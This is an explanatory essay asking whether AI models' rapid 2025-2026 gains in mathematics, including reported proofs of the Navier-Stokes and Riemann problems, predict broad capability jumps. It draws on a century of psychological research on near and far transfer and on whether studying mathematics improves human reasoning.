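# Do Gains on Narrow Reasoning Tasks Predict Broad Jumps in AI Capability?

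## What the question means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to produce text. In 2025 and 2026 these models improved faster at mathematics than at most other kinds of work, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what follows. Some see the gains in mathematics as an early sign that the same systems will soon improve sharply at law, medicine, management and scientific research. Others think the gains are mostly specific to mathematics, which is unusually easy to train models on.

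### Mathematics and other work in late 2026

In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university students, and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's coordinators graded the solutions by the criteria they use for students, and that the model kept to the 4.5-hour time limit. Google's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days.

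Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* pointed out that success on Olympiad problems, which are puzzles with known answers, did not necessarily mean progress on open research questions. AI systems nevertheless solved famous research problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work on their own and exchange messages, found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started.

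The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are spread. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's model, Claude, had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though an unreleased version had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two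 independent tools matched its theorem to the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

Progress elsewhere has been quick but less even. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many standard tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the mathematics record as of September 2026, at 170, but scores 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Claude models have tended to be stronger at software and weaker at mathematics than their general level, though Alpöge used Claude for the Riemann proof. These gaps are only a few points. OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, so the ranking depends on whose tests are used.

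Models are uneven within mathematics too. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that they did not yet seem better than all humans at every part of the subject, because at their speed they would then have produced far more results. He also noted that almost all of their most famous solutions had been counterexamples, single cases that refute a general statement. The Riemann proof does not fit that pattern, and Gowers had expected his description to go out of date quickly.

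### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, and the largest stage is pretraining. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how the network predicts the missing last word of a stretch of text, and how the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the true word slightly more probable. The procedure minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true word. Because the text covers subjects as varied as cookery, contract law and calculus, pretraining improves many abilities together.

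In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model only on example answers, such as a question followed by a worked solution, and it learns to produce similar answers. The training computation is the same as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score attempts, not example answers. Suppose the task is to add up the first 20 odd numbers, which gives 400. The model writes sixteen attempts, and three of them end in 400. The training procedure raises the probability of the word choices in those three attempts, lowers it for the other thirteen, and moves on to the next problem. It adjusts the weights to increase the expected value of a reward *r*, where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

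Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, often at great length. Later words can build on earlier ones, so the model can split a problem, try a special case, find an error and start again. RL acts on all of this text, although the reward usually depends only on the end of it, so methods that tend to lead to right answers become more common. Some of these methods, such as checking a result a second way, look useful well beyond mathematics, while others, such as a trick for summing odd numbers, do not.

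Real training mixes these ingredients. Luong and Lockhart write that for the 2025 Olympiad, Google's team trained Gemini with new RL techniques on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, added hints to its instructions and let it explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. The medal doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why developers favour mathematics

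A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Mathematics problems make good benchmarks because, as Epoch AI notes, a computer can check the answers automatically and the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge. Automatic checking also makes them good training material, because a program can mark millions of practice attempts.

With Lean, a program can check whole arguments, not just final answers. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were all unsolved the month before. The problems are stated in Lean, so a program can check a solution even when no one knows the answer.

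Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to mark. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the June round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set ten research-level problems and paid experts to grade the models' answers. The graders met for two days at Harvard but could only score the best system at "six or seven" correct, because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious. Competent judges would probably differ at least as much over a legal brief or a plan for reorganising a hospital, and a developer who wants to train on such work has to find a substitute for a checked answer.

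Companies also hope that work on mathematics will lead to broader capabilities. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that the corporate world increasingly sees the combination of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. The companies may be right, but their investment is not evidence that they are.

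### Narrow gains and broad jumps

A narrow gain is a rise above the previous trend on one kind of task, here mathematics, while most other kinds of task stay on their own trends. A broad jump is a rise well above the previous trend across many different kinds of task within a short period. Both definitions are useful only if an observer could find that no such gain or jump had occurred, which requires a list of different kinds of task drawn up before the results come in.

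The OECD's AI capability indicators provide a usable list of nine domains: vision; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; handling objects; robotic intelligence; knowledge, learning and memory; and critical thinking and monitoring one's own thought. For each domain, we can fit a trend to the best scores from the previous two years and extend it by one year. Let *s* be the actual score at the end of that year, *f* the trend's forecast, and σ the typical size of the trend's past errors. A domain has jumped if *s* − *f* is greater than 2σ. A broad jump is a year in which at least five of the nine domains jump. A narrow gain is a year in which mathematics jumps, by the same rule, but fewer than five of the domains do.

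Other cut-offs would be defensible if they were set in advance. Under this rule, a fast rise in mathematics scores counts as neither event if it continues an already steep trend, and rapid progress everywhere counts as a jump only if it is faster than the earlier rate. The tests also need room for scores to rise, because a benchmark on which models already score close to 100% cannot show a jump.

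Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that current benchmarks largely fail to measure a group of functions that includes metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and common-sense reasoning. They also trace the unevenness of AI to these functions, which shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so the training data contain little information about them. If they are right, scores could jump on every existing benchmark while these functions barely improved.

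Economic statistics are a poor substitute for tests of AI capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. On their view, a broad jump in capability could leave employment and profits almost unchanged for some time.

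### Three claims that need different evidence

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis set off an argument about this question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky says the hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes AI research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, denies that the result means general AI has arrived "or anything like that". Alpöge had guided the work over months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone.

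The two men are partly addressing different questions. Marcus describes what Claude could do in November 2026, while Yudkowsky predicts what the methods will do next, and only for work with a definite test. Heavy human guidance means the model's own ability jumped less, so there is less to extrapolate from. But it does not settle whether the same methods would work outside mathematics.

Arguments of this kind conflate three claims. One, the correlation claim, is that models that are good at mathematics are also good at other things. Researchers can test it by comparing many models' scores across benchmarks. A high correlation would not establish the cause. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which the scores reflect one underlying ability, from a "contingent" one, in which they reflect many abilities that developers improve separately.

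The transfer claim is that training a model on mathematics also improves it at other things. Researchers can test this with a controlled experiment, but not with a table of scores. They take two copies of one model, give one of them extra training on mathematics, and compare the two on law or medicine. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra raised a version of the claim, asking the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether training on games, code and other simulated settings might carry over to fields where data are hard to collect. Narayanan agreed that this was exactly the kind of thing to watch for. The answer matters because without such transfer, a model would often have to learn each job inside real organisations, at the pace those organisations work.

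The forecast claim is that a jump in mathematics predicts a broad jump. Testing it means checking whether jumps in other domains have been more common than usual after jumps in mathematics, but there are few cases. OpenAI reported that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had shown "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics", which suggests a wider rise, but the company did not name the other benchmarks.

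The correlation claim can hold even when the transfer claim fails. In a hypothetical example, a small, a medium and a large company each employ a mathematics team and a law team, and each company funds both teams in proportion to its size.

| Company | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 45 |
| Medium | 60 | 62 |
| Large | 80 | 79 |

The correlation between the two columns is 1. Suppose an experimenter now gives the medium company's model another month of mathematics training, and its mathematics score rises from 60 to 75 while its law score stays at 62. The law score doesn't change because company size produced the whole correlation. In this example, whether a jump in a company's mathematics score predicts a rise in its law score depends on what caused the jump. If the company's budget doubled, the law team has more money too, and the law score will probably rise.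 It will not rise if the mathematics team only found a better method.

### The comparison with people

Psychologists have long studied closely related claims. Since 1901 they have run experiments on transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another, and for almost as long they have debated why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. They have learned from this work which study designs mislead. The OECD expects to need psychologists as well as AI researchers to firm up its nine domains.

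The comparison with people has limits. Developers choose a model's data, size and training method, and can target whichever benchmarks customers and rivals are watching, so abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt told Quanta Magazine that models make many basic errors but also come up with subtle, original ideas, a combination rarely seen in a trained person. Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can copy a model exactly and train the copies differently, which they can't do with a student.

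The other difference is that developers train models on many things at once. Between versions, they may add code, mathematics, dialogue and scientific text and use more computing power, and they seldom publish the full details. When a new version scores higher in both mathematics and law, an outsider cannot tell whether the mathematics training helped with the law or the developer also bought better legal data.

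## Near and far transfer in human learning

Many nineteenth-century educators believed that hard subjects such as Latin, Greek and geometry strengthened attention, memory, reasoning and other general faculties of the mind, which a pupil could then apply to anything. Psychologists call this belief the doctrine of formal discipline. Schools taught many subjects side by side, much as developers now train models on many kinds of data at once, and few educators tried to separate the effects. Formal discipline implies far transfer, in which learning one task improves performance on another that has little in common with it on the surface. In near transfer, the two tasks are much alike. For example, a pupil who has practised dividing by two-digit numbers finds it easier to divide by three-digit numbers.

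Before 1890, the psychologist William James tested on himself whether practice at memorising would help him memorise faster. He timed himself learning 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo, spent 38 days memorising the first book of *Paradise Lost*, and then learned another 158 lines of the Hugo poem. The second set took longer, about 152 minutes compared with 132 for the first.

### What Thorndike and Woodworth measured

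In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested the doctrine more systematically. They measured people's performance on one skill, trained them in another until they had clearly improved, and then measured the first skill again. They chose closely related skills because their preliminary work had suggested that practice at spotting words would not improve mental arithmetic.

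In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye, using a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres as a guide. They then practised for one to two thousand trials on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area immediately after each guess, and repeated the first test. The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of the error before it, so a figure below 100 means improvement.

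| Person | Rectangles of the practised shape | Triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 61 | 83 |
| J. W. | 111 | 175 |
| W. | 26 | 118 |
| E. B. | 42 | 75 |

Five of the six people improved on the rectangles, while four improved on the other shapes and two got worse. Everyone except Be. gained more on the rectangles than on the other shapes. Be. had learned during practice that his or her guesses tended to err in one direction, and corrected for this with every shape.

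The skill was uneven even within the practised range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on pieces of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 on pieces of 42. Ten guesses at each size is a small sample, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that chance could not plausibly explain the unevenness in four of the six series they examined.

Thorndike and Woodworth found much the same in a task closer to schoolwork. One person spent about 250 minutes marking the verbs in English texts, which cut the time needed by 30% and halved the errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell by only 3% and the errors rose from 15 to 50. Five other people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy on other letter pairs improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, which each include one of the practised letters. A comparison group of eight people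 took three of the tests twice without training in between. They finished 5 to 14% sooner the second time but missed more words, so some of the trained group's gain in speed probably came from repeating the test.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads "only where identical elements are concerned in the influencing and influenced function". An element could be a habit, such as where to rest the eyes on a page, or an idea, such as a mental picture of a 49-square-centimetre rectangle to compare with a triangle. They saw no reason to believe in a general power of attention or observation that grew with use. Even at the start of research on transfer, they warned that a correlation between two skills could come from inborn abilities instead of transfer.

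The experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. The results are strong evidence that a few hours of close attention to one thing does not sharpen attention in general, but much weaker evidence about what several years of geometry might do.

### Principles and rules as elements

Charles Judd, an educational psychologist, replied in 1908 with *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence*. In his experiment, boys threw small darts at an underwater target, which looked displaced because light bends as it leaves the water. Judd taught one group how refraction works and gave the other no explanation. The groups did equally well with the target about 12 inches down, because both still had to learn the throw by practice. When Judd raised the target to a depth of 4 inches, the boys who had learned the theory adjusted quickly, while the others made large and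 persistent errors. Judd gave no detailed scores, but in 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with air rifles and found a modest advantage for boys who had received an explanation.

Judd thought that people carry over what they have understood in general terms. This contradicts the theory of identical elements less than it seems to, because Thorndike and Woodworth had allowed an idea to count as an element. But it does show that their theory is hard to test. If a law of optics, a habit and the width of a printed column can all be elements, anyone can find a shared element after seeing transfer and deny that there was one after seeing none.

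Mark Singley and John Anderson addressed this problem in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989) by describing a skill as a set of production rules, which made its elements countable. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. For example, if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at its start, then press a certain key. They tested the idea on people learning computer text editors. People who had mastered one line-by-line editor learned a second one quickly, although its commands had different names, because most of the rules for planning an edit stayed the same. They had less of a head start on an editor that displayed a whole screen of text, because it required more new rules.

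The theory predicts how much time earlier training will save on a new task. If the task requires *n* rules, the learner already knows *k* of them, and all rules take equally long to learn, earlier training should save a fraction *k*/*n* of the time. For example, if the learner already knew 30 of 50 rules, they should need only 40% of a beginner's time, and an experiment could show this prediction to be wrong. However, the count depends on how the researcher writes the rules, and writing them is far easier for using a text editor than for literary criticism or running a hospital ward.

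### Eighty digits, seven letters

The best-known case of a very large and very narrow gain is in memory for numbers. Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes an undergraduate of average memory, SF, who practiced for more than 250 hours over 25 months. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, then made the next list one digit longer if he repeated them correctly and one digit shorter if he didn't. His average span rose from 7 digits to about 80, and the longest list he repeated correctly had 82 (Chase and Ericsson, 1982, *Skill and Working Memory*).

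On the fourth day SF explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he described a new method. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. The digits 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record. Groups that could not be times became ages or dates, so 896 became the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. After about 100 sessions he was coding 95% of the digits this way. He also developed a fixed mental structure for keeping the groups in order, and with practice he stored and retrieved them faster.

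SF's span for random consonants was still about seven. His rules applied only to digits, so letters did not trigger them, as Singley and Anderson's account would predict. Chase and Ericsson did teach the system to a second person, DD, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions.

Experts in other fields show the same restriction. Chess masters can rebuild a position from a real game almost perfectly after seeing it for 5 to 10 seconds, while novices recall three or four pieces. When researchers scattered the pieces at random, players of every skill level did poorly. In one study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 of a scrambled one, and experience made virtually no difference to recall of the scrambled one.

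One student, SF, can show that such a narrow gain is possible, but not how common it is. The case matters because psychologists have used digit span to measure short-term memory and have related it to scores on intelligence tests. Practice raised SF's digit span more than tenfold but left SF's short-term memory capacity about the same.

### Noticing that a solution applies

SF had nothing that would work on letters, but people also fail to transfer when they have exactly what they need. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays will not affect the tumour. One solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

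Before the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. Others read a version in which the general divides his army the same way to stage a parade. The table shows how many then proposed converging rays.

| Experiment | What participants read first | Told that it might help? | Proposed converging rays |
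|---|---|---|---|
| II | No story | – | 8% |
| II | Parade story | Yes | 49% |
| II | Fortress story | Yes | 76% |
| IV | Fortress story and two unrelated ones | Yes | 92% |
| IV | Fortress story and two unrelated ones | No | 20% |
| V | Fortress story alone | No | 41% |

In experiment II participants could look back at the story, while in experiments IV and V they had to memorise it. Experiment IV was small. In it, 11 of the 12 people given the hint succeeded, compared with 3 of the 15 given no hint, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of those three had seen the connection. Poor memory does not explain the gap, because the two groups recalled the story about equally well (32 and 34 of its 43 propositions). In experiment V another 35% of the group found the solution once the experimenters told them to use the story, so almost half of the people who could use it did not do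 so unprompted.

Analogies also misled some people. In experiment III, participants had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of those 24, 10 went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time, which would harm healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 participants did so.

Counting the rules that two tasks share cannot fully explain the effect of the one-sentence hint. Transfer requires usable knowledge, and something must bring that knowledge to mind at the right moment, as the hint did. An experiment without a hint may find no transfer even when participants have learned something general.

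### Kinds of distance

Researchers have not used "far" consistently. *How People Learn* (National Research Council, 2000) defines far transfer as transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. By that definition, the fortress story does not test far transfer, even though warfare and medicine are very different subjects.

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), by the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, traces a century of disagreement to this kind of confusion. They describe nine dimensions along which a test can be near to the training or far from it. Three concern what people transfer: the type of skill, the change in performance measured, and the demand on memory. The other six concern the context: field of knowledge, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose of the activity, social setting, and medium. Two of the experiments above fall on these dimensions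 roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Judging areas (Thorndike and Woodworth) | Fortress story without a hint (Gick and Holyoak) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of skill | Specific: compare a shape with remembered sizes | General: divide a force and let it converge |
| Change measured | Accuracy | Whether a certain kind of solution appears |
| Demand on memory | Low: the test calls for the practised activity | High: recall the story, see that it is relevant, apply it |
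| Field of knowledge | Same | Warfare, then medicine |
| Physical setting | Much the same | Same |
| Time elapsed | Short | Minutes |
| Purpose | Laboratory exercise both times | Laboratory exercise both times |
| Social setting | Individual work | Individual work |
| Medium | Paper shapes, written answers | Written booklets |

The fortress experiment tested far transfer between fields of knowledge and made heavy demands on memory, but it tested near transfer in every other respect. Someone who needs an analogy at work five years after reading it in a textbook has a harder task than Gick and Holyoak's students. The area experiment tested near transfer in almost every respect, and people still transferred only part of their skill.

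### Working-memory training

Far transfer seemed more likely if people trained a general mechanism directly. Working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information while thinking, was an obvious candidate because people with a larger working memory tend to reason better. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi et al., 2008) became the most influential study of whether such training improves fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on earlier knowledge.

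In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, participants practised a task called the dual *n*-back. They watched squares appear in different places while hearing a series of letters, and responded whenever a place or a letter matched the one *n* steps earlier. The program increased *n* as they improved. After 8 to 19 days of practice, the trained groups had gained more than the controls on reasoning tests that looked nothing like the task. The paper reports larger gains for longer training.

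The controls, however, had been given nothing to do between the two tests. People who have come to a laboratory for weeks may try harder on the final test, or expect to do better, and either would look like transfer. Researchers can address this with an active control group, which spends the same time on another demanding activity. In 2013, Thomas Redick and colleagues compared 20 sessions of dual *n*-back with 20 sessions of a difficult visual-search task and with no training. The *n*-back group improved greatly at *n*-back, but gained no more than the other groups on any of the many tests of intelligence and other abilities.

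Most trials have been too small to settle the question individually. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) found a median of about 20 people per group. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, and detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would take around 175 people per group. Small studies that report a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. Because journals also prefer positive results, a simple average of published studies is too high.

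Meta-analysis pools the trials, usually with a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, *g* is the trained group's average gain minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation of scores before training. With a *g* of 0.3, the average trained person would score at the 62nd percentile of the control group after training.

Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016). They found far transfer in studies with passive control groups, but it almost disappeared in comparisons with active ones. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives their effect sizes against active controls: about 0.8 on tasks the same as or very similar to the trained one, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks,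 and on average less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. This steady decline as tasks become less like the trained one is close to what Thorndike and Woodworth described in 1901.

Sala and colleagues then carried out a meta-analysis of meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. Their estimates of near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks, depend heavily on the method of comparison. The estimates in the second column use only active control groups and are corrected for missing negative results.

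| Group | All control groups, uncorrected *g* | Active control groups, corrected *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Typically developing children | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Children with learning disabilities | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Adults | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Older adults | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Near transfer remains under the stricter comparison. The same two steps reduced both the overall far-transfer effect and its true variation to zero, so the remaining differences between groups and programmes were no larger than sampling error would produce. The programmes included working-memory training, music lessons, chess, video games and exercise games.

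Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet had already found in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) that training children in chess, music or memory had small to moderate effects on average, and that better-designed studies found smaller effects. They noted that chess masters and expert musicians are on average more intelligent than other people. If chess lessons do not raise intelligence, the likely reason for chess masters' higher intelligence is that intelligent people are more inclined to take up chess and to succeed at it.

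Later work has not changed this conclusion much. A 2024 trial, *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults*, gave both age groups 12 sessions of working-memory training and found little transfer in either. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review from the same year, concluded that evidence does not support far transfer from general perceptual and cognitive training for athletes, relying partly on Sala and colleagues for the psychological evidence.

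### Objections to a single effect size

Sala and colleagues describe the failure of skills to generalise as an invariant of human cognition. Barnett and Ceci had argued earlier that any single effect size for far transfer is misguided, because it averages over tests that differ on nine dimensions. They see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but say researchers have never tested many of the conditions that matter most.

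The finding of zero true variation is a partial answer. If transfer were strong for some programmes or age groups and absent for others, the effects should have varied more than chance allows. But the trials resemble one another in other ways. They train people on a repetitive activity, usually for hours, and test them immediately afterwards on standard cognitive tests. Sala and colleagues left out later follow-ups because there were so few. Their result is convincing for brain training and similar programmes, but it cannot rule out far transfer from other kinds of teaching.

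Newer reviews have started to report different kinds of transfer distance separately. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. It separates far transfer to other cognitive abilities from far transfer to everyday functioning, and effects within four weeks of training from effects at least twelve weeks after it ended.

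In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Daniel Schwartz, John Bransford and David Sears raise a different objection. They argue that the usual experiment, in which people face a new problem alone and with no chance to learn, misses much of what education is for. A person with a good background in one subject may be no better at first in another, yet learn it faster. To detect this, an experimenter teaches two groups differently, gives both the same new lesson, and then tests them. If one group does better after the shared lesson, but not without it, transfer has occurred that the usual test would record as zero. Schwartz and Taylor Martin found an advantage of this kind in a study of statistics teaching. Thorndike and Woodworth had already pointed out in 1901 that their experiments measured ability and not "the ability to improve", which practice elsewhere might still increase.

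This objection is a good reason to run different experiments, but it is a weaker defence of brain training. Few trials of working-memory programmes have tested whether people go on to learn other things faster, so there is little evidence that they do.

The length of training may matter more. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes fluid intelligence as a broad and stable property of a person's neurocognitive system, and finds it unsurprising that 10 or 12 hours on one memory task did not change it. A school subject takes hundreds of hours and teaches explicit methods along with practice. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review posted on an internet forum, reports far transfer from one- or two-semester courses in decision-making, basic statistics and spatial thinking, and from training in which people deliberately seek out situations where they will make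 mistakes. These cases are promising, but the reviewer read ten papers in full and skimmed twenty, too few to show how often well-controlled trials replicate the results.

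## Whether studying mathematics makes people better reasoners

The idea of formal discipline is much older than the nineteenth-century schools, and it included mathematics from the start. Plato thought that even slow pupils became quicker after learning arithmetic. John Locke recommended mathematics to everyone with time for it, mainly to make them "reasonable creatures" rather than mathematicians. According to *Math for AI* (2024), the hope that mathematical training will improve language models' general reasoning is based partly on findings about people.

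People who have studied a lot of mathematics do better than others on many reasoning tests. Mathematics may have improved their reasoning (a training effect), or good reasoners may have been more likely to study it (a selection effect). The same problem arises with other subjects. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) cites a newspaper article that recommended Latin and Greek because pupils who took them scored 100 points higher on a verbal aptitude test. Those pupils were probably more able to begin with, and the schools that offered Latin probably had higher standards.

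The best way to separate the two effects would be to assign teenagers at random to two years of mathematics or none. Researchers can't reasonably do this when the pupils' qualifications depend on it, so they need other methods, which vary widely in quality.

### Thorndike's high-school pupils

In 1924 Thorndike tested high-school pupils before and after a year of school and compared the gains of those who had taken different subjects. *Advanced Mathematics and Deductive Reasoning Skills* (Attridge, 2013) describes the test as one of general intelligence, with arithmetic problems and questions about word analogies and opposites. The differences between subjects were all small. French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with the largest gains, and arithmetic, geometry and algebra with gains barely above zero. A general benefit from studying mathematics would not easily explain why trigonometry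 was associated with larger gains than geometry.

Thorndike attributed the apparent benefits of hard subjects to selection. More intelligent pupils were more likely to go on to advanced mathematics, and they would have scored well whatever they had taken. Measuring gains instead of final scores corrects for differences in where pupils started. Able pupils may also improve faster, but that would have made the subjects they chose look more effective than they were, and the gains were tiny anyway. However, a broad intelligence test could miss an improvement in one particular kind of reasoning.

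### Degree courses and the rules they teach

The psychologist Richard Nisbett thought his profession had rejected formal discipline too quickly. In *Teaching reasoning* (1987), Nisbett, Fong and colleagues argued that even brief formal training in rules of inference may improve the way people reason about everyday events. Their best example was the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one does. In experiments published in 1986, people who had learned this rule with examples from one field applied it just as well in very different fields.

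Training in formal logic transferred poorly. A one-semester course of about 40 hours taught the inferences needed for a later test, but it reduced students' errors by only 3%, which could be due to chance. Nisbett and his colleagues thought that people already use a rough version of the statistical rules in daily life, which teachers can build on, but have little use for the rules of formal logic.

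In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, Nisbett describes asking people why a diner who had an excellent first meal at a restaurant might be disappointed the next time. New undergraduates almost always proposed a cause, such as a change of chef. Students who had taken a statistics course often suggested that the first meal had been good by chance, and graduate students in psychology usually gave a statistical answer. These comparisons don't rule out selection, because the graduate students may already have reasoned this way at 18.

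Lehman and his co-authors dealt with this by giving the same graduate students at Michigan a reasoning test at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third. The retested group included 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students. One statistical question asked why the leading baseball hitter often averages about .450 after two weeks, although nobody has ever finished a season at that level. Conditional questions tested "if … then" reasoning. One asked which health forms an airport official must turn over to check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera vaccination.

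The psychology students improved greatly on the statistical and methodological questions, and the medical students improved less, but still clearly. Law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Law, medical and psychology students improved on the conditional questions, but chemistry students did not. All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning, by 4 to 14%.

Selection is a poor explanation for these results. The four retested groups had started at about the same level in statistical and conditional reasoning. Many chemistry students left before the third year, and those who left had lower scores. Their departure should have raised the third-year average, but third-year chemists still showed no gain over first-year chemists. Practice with the test was not responsible either, because another 129 medical students took it twice within six weeks and did not improve on any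 of the three kinds of reasoning.

Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles, using separate groups of first-year and third-year students and adjusting for their scores on the graduate entrance examination. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Students | Statistical and methodological, first year | Third year | Conditional, first year | Third year |
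|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

The natural-science psychologists numbered only eight and nine, so their decline means little. The gain among social-science psychologists is large, and Lehman and colleagues attribute it to daily practice reasoning about uncertain events and unclear causes. Chemistry students, who presumably did more mathematics than the lawyers, learned about processes with nearly certain outcomes and took no statistics in their first two years. Studying a demanding quantitative subject did not improve these kinds of reasoning unless it taught the relevant rules.

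A 1990 study by Lehman and Nisbett, which tested undergraduates in their first and fourth years, found more support for a benefit from mathematics. Psychology and social-science students gained most in statistical reasoning, while natural-science and humanities students gained in conditional reasoning. According to Attridge, improvement in conditional reasoning correlated with the number of mathematics courses a student had taken, at 0.31 across all subjects and 0.66 among natural-science students. Squaring these correlations shows that mathematics courses accounted for about 10% of the variation in improvement overall and 44% among natural-science students.

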